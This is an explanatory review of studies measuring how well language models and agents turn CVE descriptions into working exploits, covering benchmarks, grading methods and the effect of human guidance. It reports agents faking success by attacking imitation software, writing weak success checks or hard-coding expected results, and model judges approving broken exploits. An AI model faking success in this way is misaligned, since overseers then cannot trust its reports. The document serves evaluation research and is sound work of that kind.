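# Can a language model write a working exploit from a vulnerability description, and what does human guidance add?

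## What a vulnerability description leaves out, and the kinds of help a model can get

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a rule the software ought to enforce, for instance by reading another user's data or running code on someone else's machine. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the flaw. Large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and code to generate more of both, can write exploits. In studies where they start from the public description of a flaw, their success rates range from under 10% to nearly 90%. The rates vary partly because some models are better and partly because the tests differ in what the model was given, whether it could run its own code, how many attempts counted, and whether a person intervened.

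### From flaw to exploit

A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not fixed. An *n-day* is a publicly known flaw. A flaw that becomes public before the maker fixes it is both. Only n-days have a published description, usually in the catalogue of the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) Program. The program authorises organisations, many of them software makers, to number flaws and publish a *CVE record* for each, which contains an identifier, a short description and some structured data.

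The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require a numbering organisation to have reasonable evidence that a flaw exists. The organisation should publish the record within 24 hours of making the identifier public, and must do so within 72. The record must identify at least one product, summarise the flaw in prose, link to at least one public source and give the flaw's type or cause if the organisation can determine it. It does not have to explain how to trigger the flaw, and software may generate the prose from the other fields. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* stated in 2021 that a CVE entry contains no detailed technical information. A discoverer does not need to have attacked anything, either. MITRE, the American organisation that numbers flaws when no other authority will, requires a submitter to identify what the flaw affects, categorise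 it and express a good-faith belief that it is valid and new.

The linked source is often an advisory, a notice in which the software's maker tells users which versions to replace. A *bare description* is the text of a CVE record or advisory, with nothing else. The maker also issues a patch, which is the corrected code. If the software is open source, anyone can compare the old and new code. The lines that differ are the *patch diff*, which shows where the flaw was.

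Someone may then write a *proof of concept* (PoC), code or input that shows the flaw can be triggered, often only by crashing the program. A *working exploit* goes further and gives an attacker an ability the software should deny. The most powerful such ability is *arbitrary code execution* (ACE), which means running code of the attacker's choice on the target.

A crash falls short of an exploit because the attacker does not yet control the program. In a crash, the program has accessed memory it should not have, and the operating system has stopped it. An attacker needs the program to keep running and to access memory the attacker chose. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the progress toward a full exploit into 16 abilities on five tiers, using flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. On the lowest tier, an input has to reach the lines that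 the patch changed. On the second, it has to make the vulnerable version behave differently from the fixed one, for example by crashing it. Exploit work begins on the third tier, which requires turning the flaw into a primitive, a dependable operation such as reading or writing a chosen place in memory. V8 confines such operations to a sandbox, a walled-off region of its own memory. The fourth tier therefore requires primitives that work outside the sandbox, as well as a way to learn where the operating system has placed things in memory, since it shuffles the layout to frustrate attackers. On the top tier, the attacker redirects the program and runs their own code.

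Lee and Brumley verified all of this with tests rather than relying on the model's claims. For instance, their grader credited a memory read only if the submitted code could fetch a hidden random number in three consecutive rounds. They complain that most earlier benchmarks counted a crash as success and so didn't test the hardest part of the work, which comes after the crash.

The complaint is weaker for some classes of flaw than for others. If a web application passes a visitor's text unchecked to its database, a PoC that makes the database return private rows already does most of what an attacker wants. In a browser engine, turning a crashing input into a working exploit can take weeks of expert work. A success rate for "PoCs" therefore means little unless the reader knows what kind of software it covers.

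### What the Heartbleed record contains

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a flaw in OpenSSL, a code library many web servers use to encrypt connections. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimates that the flaw exposed between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites, and reconstructs its history. Neel Mehta of Google found it on 21 March 2014, and Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Codenomicon, a Finnish firm, found it independently the next day. The flaw went from a zero-day to an n-day on 7 April, when the OpenSSL team released a corrected version and an advisory.

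NVD's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail*, the entry in the American government's vulnerability database, describes the flaw in one sentence. It lists the affected versions, two source files and the faulty feature, the "heartbeat" messages that each of two connected machines uses to check that the other is still there. It identifies the error as a read past the end of a stretch of memory, which lets a remote attacker obtain sensitive information such as private keys. INCIBE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy, adds a weakness class and a severity score of 7.5 out of 10.

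The advisory is more exact about the cause. OpenSSL (2014) attributed the leak to a missing bounds check, a test that a message is as long as its stated length, and reported that up to 64 kilobytes of memory could be exposed. The patch, *Add heartbeat extension bounds check* (Henson, 2014), narrows the search to a few lines in the function that handled heartbeat messages. A programmer who reads the added check can infer what the old code failed to test.

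This description is more detailed than most CVE records, but an exploit writer must still find out exactly what message a real server will accept, what the returned memory contains, whether it ever includes anything worth stealing, and how to recognise it. The answers depend on the web server program and what it was doing beforehand, so no description of OpenSSL could supply them.

Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large number of websites, ran into this difficulty. Its engineers had early warning of the flaw, understood the code and could trigger the leak at will on their own test server, but they searched gigabytes of the results and found no private keys. Cloudflare's *Answering the Critical Question* (2014), published on 11 April, concluded that stealing keys from most servers of the type the company used was extremely hard and probably impossible, and invited the public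 to prove this wrong. Two people did so about nine hours later, one with 2.5 million requests over the day and the other with around 100,000. The engineers lacked a fact that is in today's CVE text, which mentions private keys as a demonstrated result.

Others tried to exploit the flaw without such a contest. According to the researchers' account in SecurityWeek, the first exploit attempt in their traffic records came 21 hours and 29 minutes after disclosure. By then, the patch and a great deal of public discussion were available as well as the description. The timing is still a useful human baseline, because it shows that years before language models could help, a day was enough for a simple flaw when the fix was available.

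Heartbleed also shows that an exploit need not run code on its target. The flaw did not let attackers run code on the server or, as NVD notes, give them unrestricted access to its memory. In the entry at GCVE (2014), another vulnerability catalogue, the American cybersecurity agency CISA rates the technical impact as "partial" and exploitation as active and automatable. Cloudflare's test server kept responding through millions of malicious requests, so a test that looked only for crashes could have missed the theft of its keys. Checking for the flaw is also different from exploiting it. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet with a message that identified vulnerable servers by their replies without exposing private memory.

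The NVD page lists many links beneath the description, several of them tagged "Exploit". A test that starts from "the CVE" therefore measures something different depending on whether the model can follow those links or receives only the one-sentence description. For a flaw as famous as Heartbleed, the model's training data almost certainly included published exploits, even if the test provides only the description.

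### Two questions inside "one-shot against guided"

What a model knows at the start is separate from what happens after it has tried something. A model can be given the patch and answer only once, or work for hours from a one-sentence description. People often compare one-shot answers with guided work, which mixes these two factors, so the table separates them.

| What the model has at the start | What follows its first attempt |
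|---|---|
| Bare description: the text of the CVE record or advisory alone | Nothing: the model writes its exploit once |
| Source code of the vulnerable program | Its own test results: the model runs its code, sees what happens and tries again |
| Patch diff: the lines that the fix changed | Automated nudges: preset messages, with no person involved |
| Crashing input: a PoC that triggers the flaw | Operational guidance: a person restarts, stops or redirects the model |
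| Existing exploit, to repair or adapt | Technical guidance: a person supplies knowledge of the flaw, the target or the method |

Any entry in the left column can go with any entry in the right column, not just the one in its row, and testers often supply several items from the left at once.

An experiment in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the left-hand column matters. The researchers had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, two models now well behind the frontier, write PoCs for 100 web vulnerabilities, then ran the PoCs by hand. From the description alone, each model succeeded on 8. With the patch diff added, GPT-4o succeeded on 13 and DeepSeek-R1 on 20, and with the complete source of the changed files, they succeeded on 21 and 34. The eight successes from descriptions required little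 deduction, because three of those descriptions contained explicit details of exploitation and the other five clearly identified the cause, down to the component and parameter at fault, in programs with no further defence.

Even when the models had the description, the patch and the changed files, 81% of GPT-4o's failures and 86% of DeepSeek-R1's involved missing information about how to get from a page any visitor can open to the flawed code. A model might see what was wrong but have no way to know how to reach it. Heartbleed showed the same problem in a different kind of software. These failures suggest that a low score from a bare description largely reflects facts the tester withheld. An agent that could explore the running program might find those facts itself.

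In the right-hand column, a *single-answer test* is one where the model writes its exploit once and cannot run or correct it. An *agent* is a model that can use tools, see the results and try again. A *harness* is the program that gives the model its tools, keeps its history and determines when a run ends. Harnesses differ in the feedback they give. Lee and Brumley's agents could submit code to the grader any number of times and learn each time which of the 16 abilities they had demonstrated, whereas a real attacker would have to build those checks.

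An *automated nudge* is a preset message that the harness sends during a run. Lee and Brumley used three kinds. After fifty consecutive turns without a submission, the harness told the model to submit whatever it had. At three quarters of the turn limit, it told the model to consolidate its best result instead of starting new lines of attack. If the model stopped early, the harness told it to continue. They call this "adaptive coaching", although no person took part. They excluded the nudged runs from their main score because some models follow such messages and others ignore them, so a combined score would have mixed skill at exploitation with the tendency to follow instructions.

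*Operational guidance* means restarting, stopping or redirecting the model without supplying knowledge of exploitation. *Technical guidance* tells the model where the flaw lies, how the target behaves or which method to try. The two are hard to separate in practice. An expert who abandons three runs and lets a fourth continue has told the model nothing about the target, but may be drawing on years of experience in recognizing a promising attempt. A log of the expert's messages would show only the word "continue", not the reason for the choice.

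In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 exploited 87% of vulnerabilities when given the CVE description and 7% without it. These are the best-known figures in this field, but the experiment varied only the information the model received and kept human guidance fixed, so it doesn't show what guidance adds. *Uplift* is how much better a person does with the model than the same kind of person does without it, so measuring it requires people working without the model. Comparing a guided model with an unguided one instead measures what the person adds to the model. This is the quantity that matters where AI developers' safety frameworks tie a threshold to what a model does without human intervention.

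### Counting attempts

A model that fails once may succeed on another try with exactly the same information and help. Many researchers therefore report *best-of-k*, a score that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then all k fail with probability (1-p)^k, and

best-of-k = 1-(1-p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2 and the model gets k = 5 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so the best-of-five score is about 67%. That score is relevant to an attacker who can run five attempts on a private copy of the target and keep the one that works, while the 20% rate is relevant to an attacker who gets a single try against a guarded system.

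Scoring rules can also run the other way. Zhao and colleagues counted a vulnerability only if all three of their attempts produced a functional PoC. At p = 0.2 with independent attempts, that rule would give under 1%, against 49% for best-of-three, from the very same model. (Their attempts were not independent in practice, because they set the models to give the most repeatable output possible, so the true penalty was smaller.)

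The formula applies to one task at a time, so putting a benchmark average into it can give a misleading result. Suppose a model solves two tasks in ten on every attempt and never solves the other eight. Its average and its best-of-five score are both 20%. Real results tend to fall between that and the 67% the formula gives. On the V8 flaws where at least one run built a primitive inside the sandbox, Lee and Brumley found that about 60% to 80% of runs did so. Their best-of-three scores therefore overstate how well a single run does, but by much less than the formula would give for a uniform p of 0.2.

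## Exploits written without running any code

In a single-answer test, the model has to get every detail of an exploit right without seeing how the target responds. Human exploit writers rarely work this way, but the results still show how much a model can do by reading alone, without tools or feedback. They depend heavily on how the researchers defined success. Some ran every exploit against the vulnerable program, while others compared the exploits with a known solution or had another model grade them.

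### When somebody runs the exploit

Zhao and colleagues ran the exploits that two models wrote for 100 web vulnerabilities, given descriptions, patches and changed files. Most of the failed attempts had lacked the code that an attacker's input passes through between a page anyone can open and the flawed line, and the address of that page. The researchers traced this route by hand for each vulnerability and gave the models both the code and the address. GPT-4o's successes rose from 21 to 38, and DeepSeek-R1's from 34 to 54. Giving the models whole files instead of only the relevant functions lowered the success rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, which the researchers attributed to the surrounding code distracting the models.

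Tracing such a route takes expertise and many hours. The models therefore reached 38% and 54% with the kind of knowledge that a person giving technical guidance would provide, although they received it before they began.

The paper's highest figures, 68% for GPT-4o and 72% for DeepSeek-R1, came from refined prompts combined with feedback from running code, though its abstract presents them as the effect of the prompts. The prompts split the task into steps and included worked examples. The feedback came from two checks, each with up to three rounds. In one, a second copy of the model built a small imitation of the flawed code, which showed what happened to the *payload* (the part of an exploit that does the attacker's work) as it passed through. In the other, a person ran the PoC against the real application while a debugger recorded which files and functions it reached. A person also decided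 whether a payload had succeeded. Because of this feedback and human help, the figures don't measure what a model can do in a single answer or as an autonomous agent. They also can't show how much the steps, examples and feedback each contributed, because the researchers added all three together.

In *PentestEval*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) also ran the exploits, and they counted separately those that executed and those that achieved the intended effect. They tested nine models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7, on 12 web systems modelled on real incidents. For each weakness, the model received an expert-written entry with a description, the conditions for exploiting it and a sample PoC, along with the target's address and the aim of the attack. It then had to write a Python script or a command for an existing security tool. On average, 69% of the exploits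 ran without syntax errors, but only 26% did what they were supposed to do. The models still did better than looking up a ready-made attack in Metasploit, a public collection of exploits, which worked in under 6% of cases.

The averages may be unreliable because, for two of the nine models, the reported share of commands that achieved their aim is higher than the share that ran (0.95 against 0.01 for Qwen-Max), which is impossible under the paper's definitions. The results for Python scripts don't have this problem, and they show a wider gap between running and working, with 74% of scripts running and 20% working.

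In a separate revision task, Yang and colleagues collected 36 exploits that had failed with syntax errors and gave each model the broken code and the error message. The model could revise up to five times. About 60% of the exploits eventually ran, after two or three rounds on average. If the same repair rate held for every exploit that failed to run, nearly nine in ten of all the exploits would run after revision. The researchers tested only whether the revised code executed, so these figures are weak evidence of how many exploits worked. An error message can identify a broken line, but not a valid request sent to the wrong page.

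### What goes wrong

Yang and colleagues examined the failed exploits by hand. Nearly half lacked parameters that the attack required. An exploit for CVE-2023-25826, for example, needs twelve, and GPT-4o supplied four. In about a third, the model had altered or dropped special characters from the sample PoC, apparently treating them as mistakes, although the attack needed them to get past a filter or trigger the flaw. Other exploits relied on files, helper scripts or web addresses that did not exist, or passed unsupported options to a tool.

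Strikingly, the model left out many parameters even though it had a sample to work from. The shortened version does nothing without them. A long list of settings looks like clutter, and in ordinary programming it would be an improvement to shorten it if the program still did the same job.

A complete exploit can still fail if it rests on wrong assumptions about the target. When Zhao and colleagues asked for attacks that inject a script into a web page, nearly half of GPT-4o's payloads followed the same textbook pattern. That pattern works when an application inserts a visitor's text unfiltered at a suitable spot in the page, but many applications filter the text or place it where the pattern has no effect. At least a third of DeepSeek-R1's payloads took account of the surrounding code. Even when the two models had correctly identified the relevant parts of the code, they failed about a third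 of the time to work out a payload or set of inputs that satisfied all the conditions.

An older experiment found similar errors in much simpler programs. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (Jin, Fu and Li, 2025) tested five models on five exercises from SEED Labs, a set of teaching materials on software security. The models received the source code of the vulnerable programs but no CVE text. The researchers also made a second version of each exercise, replacing the names of variables and functions with meaningless labels so that a model could not just recall a published solution. GPT-4o prompted the models, reading each attempt and writing instructions for improving it, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then compared the final code with their own solutions and counted the errors that would stop it from working.

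No model solved any of the five relabelled exercises. GPT-4o usually made only one or two errors per attempt, which Jin and colleagues took as a sign of considerable potential. Someone who knows the subject could probably correct these errors quickly, but a novice would have a failing exploit and no indication of where the errors are.

The errors suggest that the models had learned what a typical exploit looks like better than why it works. In one exercise, every attempt used the wrong value for a length that depended on the program's memory layout. In another, on a Linux flaw called Dirty COW, 60% of attempts added locks, which stop two operations from interfering with each other, even though the exploit depended on that interference. Locks are good practice almost everywhere else, so a model trained on ordinary code would tend to add them.

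Fifteen rounds of advice did not fix this, because the model giving the advice could not test the exploit against the target either. It could spot code that looked wrong, but it could not detect when code that looked right would fail. Running the exploits against their targets would have immediately exposed many of the mistakes in all three studies, which helps explain why models do much better when they can run their own code.

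The relabelling also affected the results. Some models had solved two of the original exercises. Dolphin-Mistral, a small model without the usual restrictions, did best on the originals but made many more errors once the names had changed. Jin and colleagues did not determine whether the models had seen the exercises in training or needed meaningful names to follow the code.

### When a model reads the exploit instead

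Running exploits takes a lot of human time. Zhao and colleagues paid about $40 in total for the two models, but their team spent over 600 hours building working copies of the vulnerable applications and another 121 hours checking about 2,900 PoCs. Having a model grade code by reading it takes little effort by comparison and requires no vulnerable software.

*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this method to compare 17 models on 68 CVEs. In 46 of them, the flaw lets an attacker run code on the target from a distance (*remote code execution*), and in the other 22 it gives access to files outside the folder the program should expose (*path traversal*). The models worked from six levels of context. The lowest was the description alone, and the next added the CVE identifier. Higher levels added NVD data, an advisory from GitHub's database and finally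 other related material from GitHub. Scores rose substantially when the NVD data was added, then mostly levelled off.

GPT-5.2 judged the exploits, and nobody ran them. For each one, it received the CVE information, the exploit itself and a published exploit for the same flaw, and awarded up to 26 points on eight criteria.

Only 5 of the 26 points are for targeting accuracy, which covers whether the exploit attacks the right flaw by the right route with a suitable payload. Another 5 are for reproducibility, and the other 16 are for harmless payloads, a clear report of success or failure, readable logic, safeguards against misuse, sound implementation and documentation. An exploit aimed at the wrong part of a program could in principle earn most of those 16 points, and 16 is close to the best average that any model achieved on remote code execution. The item that most directly measures whether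 the exploit works on the first attempt is worth a quarter of a point, and the judge had to score it by reading the exploit.

The table shows some of the results at the fifth level of context, which includes the description, the identifier, NVD's data and the advisory.

| Model | Remote code execution, total (of 26) | Targeting accuracy within that total (of 5) | Path traversal, total (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|
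| o3 | 16.96 | 2.99 | 18.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.12 | 2.60 | 16.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.37 | 2.84 | 14.25 |
| Qwen3-30B | 10.44 | 1.40 | 14.86 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 9.38 | 1.03 | 10.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58 | 0.77 | 13.53 |
| GPT-5 | 4.10 | 0.35 | 7.64 |

o3 earned 65% of the available points on remote code execution, but this doesn't mean that 65% of its exploits would work, or that any particular share would. The path traversal column gives further reason for doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored less than a point above Qwen3-8B, an open model with only 8 billion parameters, and slightly below Qwen3-30B. Yet Chen and colleagues themselves cite Opus 4.6 as having found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and reproduced exploitation. They attribute the narrower gaps on path traversal to easier tasks that require less precision. That is probably part of the explanation, but a scale that barely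 separates these two models is also likely to be measuring how tidy the code is.

GPT-5, by contrast, scored low mostly because it refused to write exploits. In early tests, it refused more than 82% of requests, against around 40% for o3 and under 10% for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6. An answer without a real exploit scores zero on every criterion except the one for verifying success, which gave GPT-5 more than half of its 4.10 points. Its score is therefore a poor measure of how well it could write exploits if it agreed to. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by recording refusals separately from failures.

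Chen and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3-8B by *fine-tuning*, or further training on examples of the task. They collected published exploits for about 4,500 CVEs and had a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, rewrite them as clean, complete scripts with the reasoning spelled out. They then trained Qwen3-8B on the result. Its score rose from 6.58 to 9.38 on remote code execution, a gain of over 42%, but fell from 13.53 to 10.18 on path traversal. Chen and colleagues suggest that success on path traversal depends on memorised patterns, while remote code execution requires longer chains of reasoning, which the training emphasised.

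Only 0.26 of the 2.8-point gain came from targeting accuracy. The largest contributions were 0.87 for safety and 0.72 for reproducibility. The training examples were scripts that a capable model had tidied up, and the small model seems mainly to have learned to write tidier scripts. The scores don't show whether more of its scripts would work.

### Approval and success

A judge that reads an exploit without running it has only the description, the draft and the reference, with no information about how the target is configured, which filters sit in front of the flawed code or whether the address in the script exists. GPT-4o's exploit with four of twelve parameters could look reasonable to such a judge, particularly if the published exploit used for comparison was also incomplete. The judge may also wrongly deduct points from an exploit that reaches the same flaw by an unusual route, because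 it differs from the reference.

None of these researchers graded the same exploits both by reading and by running them, so judged scores can't be converted into success rates. Some evidence suggests that model judges can be too generous. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system of several cooperating models that reproduces known vulnerabilities. When its developers compared models as checkers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted nearly every exploit, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often overlooked incomplete checks of whether an exploit had worked. Code that convinces a reader but fails when run also wastes defenders' time, as it did after the PHP patches of October 2026, when many non-working PoCs were circulating.

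Running the code does not entirely solve this problem. In *PoC-Gym* (2026), models wrote exploits for 20 CVEs in Java software. Many candidates appeared valid when run, but some had the expected result written into the script, and others simulated the vulnerability instead of attacking the real program. To catch these, *PoC-Gym* recorded which parts of the program had executed and checked whether they included the known location of the flaw. Results also depend on how success is defined. Zhao and colleagues note that an attack on a database can count as a successful PoC even if it only causes a syntax error and extracts no data.

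Chen and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They propose keeping execution as the main test of correctness and using a model to judge qualities that a pass or fail cannot capture, such as completeness and realism. This seems sensible, because reading the code can reveal that an exploit is needlessly destructive when a successful run may not.

### Which results have aged

The success rates from 2025 are out of date as estimates of what current models can do. Jin and colleagues tested nothing stronger than GPT-4o and acknowledged that newer reasoning models might do better. Better models make fewer mistakes such as dropping characters, using unsupported tool options and miscalculating lengths, so the gap between code that runs and code that works has probably narrowed since Yang and colleagues measured it.

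The effect of missing information should last longer. If a record leaves out the page, the parameter and the filter, a better model can only make better guesses about them. DeepSeek-R1 was the stronger of the two models Zhao and colleagues tested, but it did no better than GPT-4o when given only a description. Its advantage appeared only when there was more to reason about, growing to 13 points with the changed files and 16 with the traced code.

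A model may also recall details that the description omits, since many of the programs in these tests are open source and their code may have been in its training data. Zhao and colleagues checked for memorised exploits by giving the models only a CVE identifier, and the answers had the wrong software, the wrong type of flaw and the wrong method. This suggests that the models had not memorised the exploits, but it is not conclusive, because a description that names a product and a parameter is a much better cue than a number. The risk of recall is greater in Chen and colleagues' test, where every CVE had a published exploit for the judge to use as a reference. Their set includes Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used Java library and one of the most heavily documented vulnerabilities of recent years. Newer models trained on more text may therefore improve on such tests partly through recall,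 which would help an attacker exploit an old flaw but not a newly published one.

None of this work measures how often a recent model produces a working exploit in one answer from a bare description of a flaw too new for the model to have seen. Zhao and colleagues ran the exploits, as did Yang and colleagues, but both groups used models that are now old. Chen and colleagues included models from late 2025 and 2026 but did not run any exploits.

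## Agents that start from a description and test their own attempts

An agent that can run its own exploit can use failed attempts to revise it. The agent reads the available information about the flaw, then installs a vulnerable copy of the software or connects to one that the testers have prepared. It writes an exploit and runs it. If the exploit fails, the agent reads the error message or the server's reply, changes something and tries again, until it succeeds or the harness ends the run.

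*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent using GPT-4.1 that was given the source code of an image-processing program and a short description of a flaw in it. The agent searched the code for the function named in the description, worked out which kind of image file the function handled, and found a sample file of that kind. It then built a malformed file in the same format. The program didn't crash on this file, so the agent made a small change to the file and ran the program again, and it crashed.

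In the single-answer tests, Zhao and colleagues had to trace the route to each flaw by hand and give it to the model. An agent with the code or a running target can look for that route itself. It can also correct small errors that a person would otherwise have to point out. Testing its own attempts helps the agent less when a failure gives no visible sign of what went wrong, and the process can go badly wrong if the agent mistakenly believes it has succeeded.

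### GPT-4 and fifteen known flaws

The figures of 87% and 7% quoted earlier come from Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. By "one-day" they mean an n-day flaw that a system's owner has not yet patched. They collected 15 flaws in open-source software, including WordPress plugins, Python packages and a program for running software in isolated containers. Their agent had a web browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a tool for running code. The harness was 91 lines long.

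GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87%) in at least one of five attempts. It succeeded in 40% of all attempts, which is an average of just over two successes in five for each flaw it could exploit. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two standard vulnerability scanners exploited none, although the scanners could not handle several of the targets.

Without the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited only one flaw (7%). It identified five, so finding the flaw was not the only obstacle. The harness also contributed to the low success rate. The agent tended to choose one type of attack and stick with it, and Fang and colleagues suggest that better planning would have helped. The 7% figure therefore probably underestimates what GPT-4 could have done without a description.

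A sample of 15 is too small to support a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98% for 13 successes, and from almost zero to 32% for one success. The description clearly made a difference, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The intervals also assume a random sample, but Fang and colleagues left out CVEs they could not reproduce, and they list underspecified descriptions as one reason. The 87% therefore applies to flaws whose descriptions were good enough for the researchers to work from, which seriously limits the study as a test of what a model can do with a description.

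The complaint that the targets were easy is partly fair. Five of the 15 were cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run a script in another visitor's browser, and none required corrupting a program's memory. But one WordPress flaw took the agent nearly 49 actions on average, and another attack required sending an online shop several requests at the right moment.

The agent might also have copied exploits that were already public. Fang and colleagues note that 11 of the 15 flaws appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, and that it exploited nine of those. This is a good answer to the worry about memorisation, but the agent could still have found published exploits with its web search tool. They report no run with search switched off. OpenAI asked them not to publish their prompt, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

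They put the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit, against $25 for half an hour of an expert's work. The half hour looks optimistic, because when three of the four authors later helped build a larger benchmark, the team took 5 to 24 hours to set up and exploit each flaw.

### Forty web applications

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) present that benchmark in *CVE-Bench*, where they write that the earlier studies covered too few tasks and types of attack. It contains 40 flaws in open-source web applications, all rated critical in severity and published within six weeks in 2024. The agent gets the address of a running application and, in one version of the test, the NVD description. To succeed, it must achieve one of eight results, such as reading a secret database table, logging in as the administrator or making the site stop responding. A program on the server checks for these results.

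Zhu and colleagues tried three harnesses with GPT-4o, a newer model than the one Fang and colleagues used, and gave each five attempts. Their paper reports the best result with a description as 13% in the introduction but 25% in the results section. *CyberEvolver* (2026), which collects scores on this benchmark from several papers, lists 12.5%. It also lists estimates for the best agent from an audit that found faults in the benchmark: about 57.5% before the repairs and 12.5% after.

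Even 25% is far below 87%. The two experiments tested different flaws and also used different harnesses and limits, so no single difference explains the gap. Still, the gap suggests that the choice of 15 flaws strongly affected the earlier result.

One harness, AutoGPT, did better without the description than with it. In the logs, AutoGPT sometimes found an easier flaw than the one in the CVE record when it had no description. In a payroll application, it broke in through the login form, although the CVE concerned a different page. This counted as a success because the benchmark accepted any of the eight results. An agent can therefore succeed on CVE-Bench by breaking into the application without turning the description into an exploit.

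The agent also didn't always write the exploit itself. The harness with the most successful database attacks had access to sqlmap, an existing program that finds and exploits flaws in the way websites query their databases. In one run, sqlmap confirmed the flaw, and a supervising agent then told its team to write an attack by hand. After twelve failed attempts, the team went back to sqlmap, which extracted the data. Choosing the right tool is a skill attackers need, but it is different from writing new exploit code.

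### Agents that build the target too

The CVE-Bench team prepared every vulnerable application in advance. An attacker practising on a private copy has to set up the application first, and so does CVE-GENIE, the system described in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*. Given a CVE identifier, CVE-GENIE downloads the source code of a vulnerable version and collects the description, weakness type, patch, and any advisories and PoCs linked from the record. One model condenses this into notes. Other models install the software, write an exploit, and write a separate program to check whether the exploit worked.

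Its developers ran it up to three times on each of 841 CVEs published between June 2024 and May 2025, after the training cutoffs of its two main models. It reproduced 428 of them, or 51%, at an average cost of $2.77 per CVE. A CVE counted as reproduced if the exploit had the effect given in the CVE record, which for some flaws is only a crash. The success rate was 73% for code libraries, 45% for web applications and 18% for desktop programs. The agents could only type commands, so they could not handle flaws that require clicking through a graphical interface.

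Installation results varied most from run to run. In one case, an agent changed a system setting that made everything it tried afterwards fail, and a clean restart solved the problem. On a test set of 60 CVEs, repeating failed runs kept producing new successes until about the seventh run. Restarting a stuck agent is one form of operational guidance, but here the restarts followed a fixed rule, so nobody had to judge which runs were worth repeating.

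False success was a harder problem. When an installation failed, some agents built a simplified imitation of the software and attacked that instead. CVE-GENIE therefore has *critic* models that read the working agents' logs and either accept the result or send back comments. In one case, the program that checked the exploit only looked for an error's name in the output, which the exploit could have printed without triggering the error. After the critic rejected this check, the agent wrote a stricter one that confirmed the software's version and where in the code the error arose.

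The developers tested how much these parts helped on 15 CVEs that the full system reproduced reliably. Without critics, the system reproduced 8, and false reproductions rose by 47%. Without any feedback between the parts, it reproduced 5, and a single agent with the same tools reproduced none. But the critics were better at detecting serious problems than at getting them fixed. Agents usually repaired small omissions after one comment, but an agent that had built an imitation often still had one after five rounds of criticism.

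Results on the same 15 CVEs show how much the extra information helped. With up to three runs each, the system reproduced 10 without the patch, 11 without the advisory and PoC, and 9 with only the description and the source code. The last result, 60%, probably overstates the rate for CVEs in general, because the developers had deliberately chosen CVEs that were easy for the system.

An agent may also have something to copy when the PoC is missing. For one flaw in a Python library, the developers removed the advisory and its PoC but left the patch. The patch included a regression test, added by the library's maintainer, that was almost identical to the PoC, and the agent worked from that test.

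In the large run, how much a public PoC helped depended on the type of flaw. For cross-site scripting, the success rate was about 46% with or without one. For flaws that expose private information, it was 75% with a PoC and 22% without. A possible explanation is that a standard attack is enough for cross-site scripting, while exploiting an information leak requires details specific to the program.

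Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, describe a similar pipeline that used GPT-4o to reproduce 71 of 102 CVEs, at about $0.50 each and in under five minutes on average. It searched the web as well as the links in the CVE record, and 48 of the 71 reproduced CVEs had a public PoC. The researchers picked the CVEs by hand, and 15 of the 71 were flaws in one library, TensorFlow, so the 70% success rate is not comparable with CVE-GENIE's 51%.

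People also contributed to 11 of the 71 successes. In seven, they intervened after the pipeline ran out of debugging rounds, and in four, they confirmed a result that the automatic tests could not. Without those 11, the success rate falls from 70% to 59%.

Lotfi and colleagues describe the help as asking the model targeted questions rather than fixing the code, which sounds like operational guidance, but their account of one case suggests that they also gave technical guidance. The exploit for a flaw in Sudo, a program that lets Linux users run commands as an administrator, was correct but kept failing because the Linux distribution had already fixed the flaw without moving to a newer version number. The researchers realised this and installed a vulnerable version from the original source, which took knowledge of the target. An agent that sees only a failed attack has no obvious way to tell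 whether the exploit is bad or the target is not vulnerable.

Descriptions can also be wrong. The CVE text for one TensorFlow flaw gave a minimum size for the file that triggers it, but a file of that size did not work. A PoC linked from the CVE record used a much larger file. If the model had been allowed only one answer, it would have failed by following the description exactly.

### Four levels of information

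CyberGym is the largest test of how information affects an agent's success. Wang and colleagues took 1,507 flaws in 188 projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of random inputs. The agent has to write a PoC, in this case an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the fixed one.

Level 0 gives the agent only the vulnerable program's source code. Level 1, the standard setting, adds a description of the flaw. Level 2 adds a record of which functions were running when a known PoC crashed the program, and level 3 adds the patch and the corrected code. At every level, the agent can submit inputs, see the result and try again.

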